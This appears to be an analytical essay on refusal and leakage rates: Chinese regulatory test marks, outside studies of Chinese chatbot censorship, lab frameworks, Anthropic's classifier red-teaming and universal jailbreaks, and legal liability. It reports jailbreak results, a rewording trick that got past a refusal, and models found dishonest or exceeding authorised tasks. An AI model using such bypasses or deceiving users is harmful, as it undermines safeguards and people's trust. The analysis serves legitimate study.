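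Assessors then draw random samples from the banks. They check 1,000 answers for the 31 risks by hand and at least 1,000 by software, and the pass mark is 90% for both checks. They check refusals by hand, using 300 questions from each of the other two banks.

Because the company writes the questions, it can also influence their subjects and difficulty. The minimum numbers for each risk add up to only 1,130 of the 2,000 output questions, so the company chooses the subjects of the other 870. A model that fails on 3% of blunt questions might fail on 20% of devious ones. The pass mark is the same for both, so a company that writes devious questions has to control its model far more strictly to pass.

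Companies seem to have prepared many more questions than the minimum. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report that the regulator wanted 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, and 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline. About half of the questions to be declined concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

Press accounts have made the marks sound stricter and odder than they are. Up to one sampled answer in ten may contain a listed risk, but TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* gives the impression that a model must handle all 2,000 questions correctly. The article relays the Wall Street Journal's description of a trade in coaching chatbots for the test. The 5% limit on refusals covers only the questions a model must answer, though a 2024 report quoted in Language Log's *Government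 dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* says that models should reject no more than 5% of the questions put to them.

### The chance of passing

With a sample of 300 forbidden questions, a model may answer 15 and pass. If p is the share of such questions that it answers in the long run, and the questions are independent, its chance of passing is the sum, for k from 0 to 15, of

C(300, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(300 − k)

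where C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 300.

| True answer rate | Expected number answered out of 300 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9 | 98.0% |
| 5% | 15 | 56.8% |
| 8% | 24 | 2.9% |

The test is reasonably good at catching a model that answers 8% of forbidden questions, but little better than a coin toss for one exactly on the limit. To have a 95% chance of passing, a company needs a model that answers no more than about 3.4% of forbidden questions. A model exactly on both this limit and the limit for refusing harmless questions has only about a 32% chance of passing both tests, so a cautious company should aim well inside both limits.

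A less cautious company could try again with a new sample, because the standard sets no limit on how many samples a company may draw when it assesses itself. A model with a true rate of 5% would have a 92% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

The size of the bank matters too. If it holds only the minimum of 500 questions and the model always treats the same question the same way, a model that answers 3% of them answers exactly 15, so it can't fail whichever 300 the assessors draw.

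A model can also pass despite failing completely on one subject. The refusal bank needs only 20 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks. Suppose a model answers all 20 questions about separatism and refuses everything else in a bank of 500. It would answer 12 of the 300 sampled questions on average and pass about 95% of the time. It's hard to imagine the Cyberspace Administration accepting that result, which is one reason to think its own tests are more selective than the published ones.

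Limits on users make up for some of the leakage. The 2024 document told companies to act, for example by suspending service, against anyone who entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day. If each try has a 5% chance of getting an answer and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is 14% in three tries and 23% in five. The 2025 standard keeps the rule but lets each company choose the numbers. A company that chose twenty would lose most of this protection, because the chance of at least one success would rise to 64%.

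### Why software has to report 98%

The standard sets different pass marks for people and tools only for training data. At least 96% of a sample must be free of the listed risks when people check it by hand, and at least 98% when keywords or a classifier check it. The standard therefore appears to allow half as much bad material when a machine does the checking, up to 2% rather than up to 4%.

The 98% pass mark for software is no stricter than the 96% mark for people if the software misses half the bad items, because each mark applies to the pass rate the checker reports. Suppose 4% of the items in a dataset are bad. People who recognise all of them will report a pass rate of 96%, and a tool that finds only half will report 98%, so the same data just passes both checks.

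Pinterest's equation for correcting prevalence figures for labelling errors also applies here, because the qualified rate a tool reports is 1 minus the measured prevalence. With no false alarms, a tool that finds a quarter of bad items will pass data that is 8% bad. A tool that finds 90% will pass data only if it is at most 2.2% bad, which is stricter than a perfect check by hand. False alarms also make the mark stricter. If a tool finds half of the bad items but wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, the data can be only about 2% bad. Keyword lists flag plenty of innocent text, so for some companies the 98% mark may be the harder one to meet.

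The drafters don't explain the difference. Sampling error can't account for it, because if 4% of items are bad, the result from a sample of 4,000 typically varies by only about 0.3 percentage points. The drafters probably set a higher mark for software to allow for the bad items it misses. If they generally preferred to hold machines to a higher mark, they would presumably have done the same for the model's output, where checks by hand and by software share the 90% mark.

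The people who label training data face a harsher rule. The company has to check a sample from each ordinary batch by hand and discard the whole batch if the sample contains any illegal or unhealthy content. But the standard doesn't fix the size of the sample, so a batch with some illegal content can still pass. If 1% of a large batch is illegal, a sample of 50 items will reveal it about 39% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 95% of the time.

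### What Chinese models refuse

Outsiders who tested Chinese models with their own questions mostly found refusal rates far below 95%. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, generally 100 times each. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60%, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8%. DeepSeek and one of the American models date from 2025, and the rest from 2023. ChatGLM's version predates the 2023 rules, so its low rate is consistent with regulation having raised refusals, though Pan and Xu warn that their study can't establish this.

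DeepSeek answered 64% of the 145 questions, but that figure is not its leakage rate. Pan and Xu considered 30 of the questions less sensitive, and the Chinese models refused far fewer of those. More importantly, a model can answer a question and still comply with the rules. One Chinese model, asked about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall and said that the government manages the internet according to law. An assessor would probably pass this answer. Another model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist, which is useless to the reader but reveals no forbidden information.

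*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) likewise found that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refuse more questions about Chinese political figures than about figures from elsewhere. But models from the same country, and even the same company, can differ widely. For *R1dacted* (2025), researchers gave QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, the 10,030 prompts they had used to study censorship in DeepSeek's R1. QwQ-32B clearly refused 13, or about 0.1%, most of them about the 1989 massacre in Tiananmen Square.

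This is puzzling, because the standard's 90% mark applies to what the model produces before any other software processes it. QwQ-32B may have given the official line instead of refusing, or most of the prompts may not have belonged in a bank of forbidden questions. Companies may also rely more on outside filters than the standard assumes. Woo (2025) reports in *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* that much of the censorship vanished when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers.

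Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) studied those filters in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. In March 2025 they asked five public chatbots 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each. They could tell when software outside the model had blocked a question or an answer by reading the traffic between the chatbot and the user's browser.

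| Service | Questions that filters blocked at least once, depending on language |
|---|---|
| Baidu | 74–83% |
| Kimi | 46–51% |
| DeepSeek | 35–38% |
| Qwen | 20–30% |
| Doubao | 4–8% |

Doubao may refuse or follow the official line without help, so its low figure doesn't mean that ByteDance, its owner, is lax. In 2024 a laboratory at Fudan University gave a ByteDance model the top score, 66.4%, for safe answers to difficult questions about socialist values, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations*. That is far below the 90% that TC260 had set that February, which shows how much scores depend on the choice of questions.

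When the filters on users' questions at Qwen, DeepSeek, Doubao and Kimi blocked a question, they blocked it all five times. All four services blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both forms of Chinese. Filters on the models' answers were much less consistent. Of 349 questions whose answers a service blocked at least once (counting each service and language separately), only 29 had their answers blocked every time. These filters also often acted late. DeepSeek and Qwen typically sent almost the whole answer to the user's computer before withdrawing it, and sometimes the user could briefly read it on the screen.

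### Registration and enforcement in practice

By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed national registration, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records another 48 in January and February, and its notice for March and April adds 72, for a total of 868. We can't tell how hard the test is from these totals without knowing how many applicants failed.

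The published enforcement figures mostly concern offences other than missing the pass marks. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that in 2025 the city's regulator acted against cloned voices, unregistered services and tools that undress people in photographs, and took down about 2,700 AI agents. MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) reports that a national campaign begun in April 2026 had also deleted more than 6 million posts by early July. These figures count removals without a denominator, and none of the reports describes a company losing its registration because its model scored too low.

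Regulators have nevertheless pressed companies to tighten political filtering. Pan and Xu quote the Cyberspace Administration's account of its 2025 campaign in Beijing, which praised companies including 360 for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content more accurately. They also cite a Carnegie Endowment report that specialised teams audited models for high rates of appropriate answers to political questions, but the description does not specify how high.

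### Does Beijing demand near-perfect control?

*Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three chatbots in Chinese and found that all of them "strictly align" with the official position, especially on the political system, ideology and territorial claims. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some that foreign developers had built on Chinese models, and found none entirely free of official guidance.

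The written marks are clearly looser than that. They allow a model to answer one forbidden question in twenty and to produce risky content in one sampled answer in ten. Users should see fewer failures, because the test questions are harder than what users ordinarily ask and outside filters can block some of what the model lets through. But a regulator that wanted near-perfect control could have required 99%. In the early field studies, leakage estimates for users' posts about protests ranged from below 20% to 70%. The limit for chatbots looks stricter, but the comparison is weak because it sets a company's own test questions against posts that people wrote in earnest.

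On a few subjects, such as Tiananmen, chatbots block questions so consistently that almost nothing leaks, at least when the user asks directly. On other subjects, wording matters a great deal. Colville and colleagues asked DeepSeek in English how to organise anonymous cross-border protests, and it refused. When they removed the word "anonymous", it gave a short list of suggestions with a reminder to obey local laws. Matt Sheehan told Woo that, in English, Chinese chatbots can be easier to trick than American ones into giving dangerous information, such as how to make a bomb.

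The limit on needless refusals also suggests that the authorities care about more than preventing leaks. Woo's sources say that they worry about regulating too much and falling behind the United States. Both limits are 5%, but they still allow many more wrong refusals than leaks, because harmless questions vastly outnumber forbidden ones in ordinary use. If 1% of a million questions were forbidden and a model was exactly at both limits, it would answer 500 questions it should have refused and refuse 49,500 it should have answered, or 99 wrong refusals for every leak.

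Companies seem to fear leaks much more than needless refusals, since they are responsible for what their chatbots write. DeepSeek's filter blocked answers to "Who is the leader of China?" in at least four of five attempts in every language, apparently because the answers contained Xi Jinping's name. That question would fit naturally in the bank of questions that a chatbot must answer.

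## AI laboratories' limits and test results for refusals

xAI, Elon Musk's American AI company, set a limit close to China's limit of one forbidden answer in twenty. Its *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) required any new version of the chatbot Grok to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" questions about biology and chemistry before release, on a test that xAI had developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The revised version, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (December 2025), kept the same limit.

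On a test of 300 questions, the limits allow a Chinese model to answer 15 and a Grok model to answer 14. Many of the Chinese questions are about politics, while xAI's are about steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. xAI wrote its August framework to address disasters that kill more than a hundred people or do over a billion dollars of damage. Under the cost rule, leaks about such weapons call for a much lower limit than leaks about censored history, so it is odd that the two limits are nearly the same. xAI didn't explain how it chose 1 in 20. It may have counted on other safeguards, or thought that a single answer would rarely help an attacker much.

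xAI's test also contained harmless questions, but the company set no limit on refusing them. A model that refused everything would have met xAI's condition and failed the Chinese test.

### What became of xAI's number

Critics objected that xAI hadn't said whether the limit covered only plain questions or also jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get round a model's safeguards. A model can do very well on plain questions and badly on jailbreaks. The critics also pointed out that an average over a fixed list of questions can't show whether one attack works every time.

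The August framework also required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts the answer it gives to a neutral question. About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model whose model card gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous fields and that few people would use it as a general assistant, but the framework made no exception on these grounds. In practice, xAI therefore tolerated much more dishonesty than its framework allowed. This suggests that the company treated its limits as flexible, though it isn't evidence that xAI also broke the limit on restricted questions.

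In September 2025, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* reported that the company's measures against misuse "curtail a majority of the risk", which would be true even if 49% of the risk remained.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, gives no answer rate. xAI now promises to release a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable", after allowing a safety margin and weighing the scale of the possible harm, its probability and the strength of the safeguards. The new version borrows some of its terms from an EU code of practice. The old number was a weak safeguard, since xAI also controlled the test. But outsiders could at least notice when the company missed a numerical limit, as they did with Grok Code Fast 1, and nobody outside xAI can check whether a risk is "acceptable".

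### Limits written in words

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses similar language. It wrote in 2025 that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for developing powerful models, allows a release if safeguards can reduce the risks "to acceptable levels". OpenAI published no number for its GPT-5.6 "safety bar" either.

The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, identifies levels of capability at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. These levels determine when a company needs safeguards, but they don't limit how often those safeguards may fail.

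Anthropic also ties its safeguards to a model's capabilities. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released in September, treats it as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones. Anthropic therefore gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as its earlier model Claude Fable 5.

There is a respectable argument for avoiding a fixed number. Roughly,

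expected harm = attempts × answer rate × chance that an answer leads to harm × size of the harm

A laboratory can measure the answer rate on a given test, but it can only guess at the other three factors. If a new model's answers are ten times as useful to an attacker, the answer rate has to fall from 5% to 0.5% to keep the expected harm the same. A fixed limit of 5% would therefore allow more expected harm as models improve. But the same argument supports a limit that tightens as capabilities grow, and a company could publish one.

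### What Anthropic's classifiers let through

The most detailed public results on leaks about weapons come from Anthropic. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of filters, one for what users write and one for what Claude answers. Anthropic starts with a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution. Claude uses the list to generate many example requests and answers, and Anthropic trains the filters on them.

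Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting outsiders to break it. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single method, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody succeeded. But Anthropic was unwilling to run the prototype because it refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power, so the company built a version that did less of both.

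Anthropic tested the revised version of its classifiers with 10,000 attack prompts it had generated. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in the sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

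In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration of its defences to the public for a week and invited people to try to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations. The defences held for five days. In the last two days four participants got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

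The number of leaks depends on whether a single forbidden answer counts as a leak or only a method that works on all the questions. All 339 participants got a forbidden answer to the first question, but the 300,000 conversations produced only one method that worked on every question.

Anthropic argued that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could fix a weakness or investigate users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers. Both points are fair, although a determined attacker could take much longer than a week.

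### The cheaper version of 2026

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage successor to the original Constitutional Classifiers. The first stage checks the model's internal activity on all traffic, using very little compute. When this check finds something suspicious, a stronger classifier reads the question and answer together and decides whether to block the exchange.

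| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38 percentage points more than without it | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Attack testing by people | about 3,700 hours | over 1,700 hours |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 1 | 0 |

The refusal figure for 2026 comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Out of a million harmless requests, the new system would refuse about 500 more than Claude alone, and the old one about 3,800 more.

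Two stages reduce overblocking because both have to flag an exchange before the system blocks it. If the first stage flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second wrongly blocks 1% of those, the system refuses only 0.05% of harmless exchanges. But two stages also increase leakage, because forbidden exchanges that the first stage misses never reach the second. If the first stage misses 2% of forbidden exchanges and the second misses 3% of the rest, total leakage is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or about 4.9%. It therefore makes sense for the first stage to raise far too many alarms, since its false alarms use a little computing instead of annoying a user.

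*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers made 198,000 attempts to bypass the new system and found one high-risk vulnerability. No single attack got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would.

These results are only weak evidence that the new system is harder to break. If testers still found one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, as in the public demonstration, they would find none in 1,700 hours about 63% of the time. If we count all four people who got eight answers in the demonstration, the chance of no such success in 1,700 hours falls to 16%. Both calculations assume a constant rate of discovery, which is doubtful because all four successes came in the last two days. More convincing evidence comes from a direct comparison, in which attackers succeeded less than half as often against a classifier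 that read both sides of the conversation as against the separate filters.

Some attacks also make the model's answers worse, lowering its score on a test of PhD-level science from 74% to as low as 32%. A leaked answer may therefore be much less useful than the model's ordinary work. Anthropic finds this only partly reassuring, because the damage varied and attackers may find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

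*Constitutional Classifiers++* refers in its conclusion to "stringent false positive and computational constraints required for deployment". The researchers therefore had to keep overblocking and computation within limits, and they reduced leakage as far as they could within those limits. xAI's old framework instead limited leakage and set no limit on overblocking.

### Why 99% and one jailbreak can mean failure

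Suppose people send a model a million forbidden requests and it refuses 99% of them. Then someone discovers a universal jailbreak that always works, and 1,000 of the million requests use it. The number of forbidden answers rises from 10,000 to 10,990, and the refusal rate falls from 99% to 98.9%, a change that would barely show on a chart of test scores. But the people who use the jailbreak get every answer they want, and they are probably more dangerous on average than those who simply asked.

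A weapon project also needs many answers. If each attempt at a question succeeds 4.4% of the time, independently of the others, an attacker needs about 182 attempts on average to get answers to eight questions. About 174 of these fail, and each failure gives the company a chance to notice and suspend the account. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker needs only eight attempts.

This is why Anthropic now reports the worst attack anyone found as well as averages. It found no "critical-severity" jailbreak for Opus 5.5. Anthropic reported the same result in the card covering the slightly older Claude Fable 5.1, and acknowledged that the cyber classifiers would keep blocking some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution".

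A laboratory may count any universal jailbreak as a failure and still accept that some will occur. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its classifiers "may not prevent every universal jailbreak" and recommended using other defences alongside them. Its practical aim was to make jailbreaks hard to find and quick to fix.

### Refusal rates on ordinary test questions

Laboratories publish their routine results in system cards. For forbidden requests, Anthropic reports the percentage of harmless responses, and subtracting this from 100% gives the leakage rate on that test. The figures below come from Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, a commentary called *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, and *Section 8* of an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview.

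| Model | Forbidden requests that got a harmful response | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.24% | 0.13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.22% | 0.23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.73% | 0.71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2.16% | 0.06% |

All of these rates are below the Chinese limits for both kinds of error. But each company wrote its own questions, and Anthropic added a category on illegal drugs when it tested Mythos Preview. In that category, Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time and Opus 4.6 failed less than 5% of the time. This accounts for almost all of the difference between the two models' results.

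Mythos Preview gave about three times as many harmful responses as Opus 4.6 and refused about a twelfth as many harmless requests. This looks more like a change of threshold than a change in the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. There are similar trade-offs in cybersecurity. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious programming requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. By contrast, when Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, it helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison and refused malicious requests least often.

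Anthropic released Opus 5.5 even though the model gave harmful responses to plain forbidden requests slightly more often than its predecessor, Opus 5. Most of the increase again concerned illegal substances. In longer conversations, the new model did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. The company evidently tolerates a small rise in harmful responses about drugs, but for cyberattacks it accepted more false alarms in exchange for what it called a "temporarily wider safety margin".

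OpenAI's results show how much leakage depends on whether the questions are attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, so leakage fell from 41% to 8.5%. Even 8.5% would exceed the Chinese test's 5% limit, but that test doesn't consist of jailbreaks, and OpenAI also runs classifiers that may stop what the model lets through. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists separate tests for difficult prompts, fixed attacks and attacks that develop over several turns, so the model has no single leakage rate.

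Google DeepMind reports changes from one model to the next instead of absolute rates, as in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Its *Gemini 3.7 Flash* reports a text safety score 1.17 percentage points worse than Gemini 3.6 Flash's and describes the two models as performing similarly. That description is fair if the older model broke the rules in 30% of test cases, but if it broke them in 1%, the rate more than doubled. Small increases can also add up over a series of models without any single card showing a large one.

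Outside tests avoid some of these problems because they use the same questions for every model. The benchmark *RefusalBench* sorts its questions into harmless, borderline and dual-use ones. An answer to a dual-use question could serve either legitimate work or an attack.

| Model | Harmless questions refused | Borderline questions refused | Dual-use questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 91% | 100% |
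| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 54% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 3% | 17% |

Opus 4.6 refused 33% of this benchmark's harmless questions but only 0.71% of those in Anthropic's own test, most likely because the benchmark's harmless questions resemble dangerous ones much more closely than Anthropic's do. Grok refused all but 18% of dual-use questions. This doesn't mean that it exceeded xAI's former 5% limit, because a company may be willing to let its model answer some of them.

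The table is still useful for comparing companies. Anthropic's model refused every dual-use question but also refused many harmless ones, while Google's answered most of the dual-use questions. Grok came closest to separating the two groups, refusing most dual-use questions and almost no harmless ones. The differences between companies on this test are far larger than those between successive Anthropic models. *GPT-5.6 The System Card*, a commentary on OpenAI's document, sensibly suggests that laboratories run their tests on each other's models, because it is hard to know whether a score is good without such comparisons.

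### The model OpenAI shelved and the one it repaired

Companies reveal more about their tolerance when they hold a model back. In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

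OpenAI released GPT-5.6, so it tolerated at least that model's rate of forbidden sexual content. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so it did not tolerate that model's level of misaligned behaviour, though no number for that limit has been published. The two limits can't be combined into a range because they concern different failures. The Astra decision shows that OpenAI's standard is strict enough to stop a flagship release, at least for a model that deceives people or exceeds its instructions. It shows much less about how many forbidden questions OpenAI would let a model answer.

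OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 26 October 2026. It covers another model in the same series, GPT-6.1 Terra.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, SecureBio tested it with different safeguards switched on (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). One test consisted of requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. Every version refused throughout with OpenAI's full production safeguards, but an early version rarely refused without the separate biological classifiers. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The updated model refused every request on the test even without the classifiers.

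OpenAI thus repaired a leaking layer even though SecureBio had found no leak in the complete system on that test. The repair was worthwhile because the layers' miss rates multiply. If the classifiers miss 1% of forbidden requests and the model refuses 95% of those, 0.05% get an answer. If the model refuses none of them, 1% get an answer, which is twenty times as many. A company that tested only the complete system might not notice this difference until somebody got past the classifiers.

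### Leaks that nobody reports

According to both of xAI's 2025 frameworks, leaks from chatbots are harder to manage than leaks on social media because people mostly use chatbots in private, so there is usually no third party to complain. Social media platforms rely heavily on user complaints to discover new kinds of abuse.

If 1,000 people see a forbidden post and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it, the platform will receive at least one report about 63% of the time. A chatbot's forbidden answer usually has one reader, who asked for it and doesn't want the gap in the controls closed. The same gap could therefore stay open much longer in a chatbot than on a platform, which is a good reason to demand a lower leakage rate before release. xAI mentioned private use as a difficulty in managing risk but didn't conclude that the leakage rate should be lower, and it accepted an answer rate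 of almost 5% in the same document.

xAI's argument is weaker for companies that monitor their own traffic. OpenAI scans certain conversations automatically, and Anthropic has described watching for users who repeatedly set off its classifiers. Software made most of Meta's removal decisions in the EU, so platforms don't depend only on complaints either. Privacy also limits some kinds of harm, since an insult in a private chat reaches only one person, who probably requested it. The argument is strongest for weapon instructions.

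Grok is partly an exception because it also answers people publicly on the social network X, which xAI has presented as a way to spot problems quickly. xAI left the private-use argument out of its June 2026 framework, which lists user feedback and public comments on X among its sources for learning of incidents. Neither source is likely to reveal someone who wanted a forbidden answer and got it.

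## Who answers for a leak in law

When a user posts a forbidden picture on X, the company hosts something another person made, but a picture that Grok makes and posts in reply comes from the company's own product. Nobody can sue or prosecute Grok, so injured people and regulators have good reason to turn to the company. If courts treat the two cases differently, companies might tolerate fewer leaks from a chatbot than from their users for purely legal reasons.

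This explanation covers machines that write content but not those that check it. In December 2024 a federal court in California held in *Ryan v. X Corp.* that a platform keeps its usual legal protection when it moderates with generative AI, according to *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. On that view, a platform is no more liable for a post that software missed than for one that a reviewer missed.

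### Posts that a platform only hosts

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information someone else provided. *Does Section 230 Protect AI?* (Brown, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which a person who defames someone on Facebook is responsible and Meta isn't. The protection applies even when the service knows about the content. Fortune (2025) cites a 1997 case in which the internet company AOL escaped liability for defamatory posts even though the victim had complained to it.

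American platforms can therefore tolerate many leaks, including ones they know about. In September 2026 a judge in California dismissed a proposed class action that accused Google of advertising its app store as safe while letting in many scam apps. Section 230 barred the claims, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*, though the plaintiffs may amend them. Section 230 has exceptions, including for federal crimes and intellectual property. Since May 2026 the Take It Down Act has also required platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request.

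The EU's Digital Services Act gives hosts less protection. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for a user's illegal content as long as it doesn't know about the content, or removes it quickly after finding out. A sufficiently clear complaint counts as knowledge. Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor what users store or to search for signs of illegal activity.

Suppose all 500 leaks in the million-post example are illegal, and the platform leaves up 100 that users have reported. In the EU, the exemption would cover only the other 400. In the US, Section 230 would cover all 500 unless an exception applied. A platform can report that its software misses half of all violations, as Facebook seems to have done, without becoming liable for any particular missed post, because knowing the leakage rate does not mean knowing about that post.

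### Where the host's protection ends

The largest platforms in the EU must also reduce the risks that their services create as a whole. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to do this for scam advertisements, which had appeared in the EU billions of times. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had not put in place measures to detect fake accounts that post such advertisements in bulk. Meta could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for these failures, even if it didn't know about any single advertisement.

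In the US, plaintiffs have had more success when they sue over a platform's design instead of its users' posts. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for allegedly addictive features that had harmed a child's mental health. On 10 April the highest court in Massachusetts let a similar suit against Meta proceed, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026). Courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects algorithmic recommendations. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that it did not protect TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child, but a New York appeals court ruled in July 2025 that recommendations remain protected.

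Even a host that is certain to win may now have to spend more on lawyers. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability and not an immunity from being sued, Techdirt reports. A platform that loses an early motion based on Section 230 therefore can't appeal immediately. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that platforms will face long and costly lawsuits before winning dismissal. The ruling makes each miss more expensive, so under the cost rule platforms should block more.

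### Text that a company's model wrote

Section 230 protects a company from liability only for information that came from someone else, and under the statute anyone who helped to create or develop the information is a source of it. A chatbot's maker seems to fit that description. Daily Journal cites the law professor Eugene Volokh's answer to the possible defense that a model only remixes other people's words, which is that people also rearrange words they have read or heard and can still commit defamation.

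As of August 2026, no court had settled the question, though Crowell & Moring expected courts to take it up soon. The closest ruling concerns advertising. On 24 March 2026, in *Bouck v. Meta*, a federal court in California let a suit proceed on the theory that Meta's AI tools could make the company a creator of unlawful advertisements. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out that the court accepted the plaintiffs' allegations as true for this ruling, and that other courts need not follow it.

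Most suits over chatbots have avoided Section 230 by treating the chatbot as a badly designed product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. On 21 May 2025 a federal court in Florida declined to dismiss the case. It held that the defendants plausibly owed a duty of care because the risks of humanlike chatbots were foreseeable, and it postponed ruling on the defences available to publishers, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle this and several other cases on undisclosed terms, so the court never ruled on those defences.

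OpenAI faces many more suits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued in August 2025. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, the same day that four private plaintiffs filed suits in San Francisco. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of the earlier California cases now proceed together as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. The eight states mainly argue that OpenAI falsely advertised its products as safe. A similar argument failed against Google's app store, so these cases could show whether it can succeed against a company that generates content instead of hosting it.

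A woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would suit a company that hosts other people's content. It is stronger for the gunman's plans than for ChatGPT's replies, which OpenAI's own system produced.

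Courts have ruled both for and against AI companies in defamation cases. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had made up an accusation of embezzlement against him. On 19 May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable reader would take the output as fact. The court also treated OpenAI's extensive work to reduce false output as evidence that it had not been negligent. In Germany, the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google, whose AI search summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court classed the summaries as Google's own content, according to Techdirt. Google had not responded properly to the publishers' complaint, so it might have been liable even if the court had treated it only as a host.

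An American company could also claim that its model's output is its own speech, protected by the First Amendment. But that would make it harder to argue under Section 230 that the words were somebody else's. Crowell & Moring warn that generated content may have neither protection.

### The producer's responsibility in China

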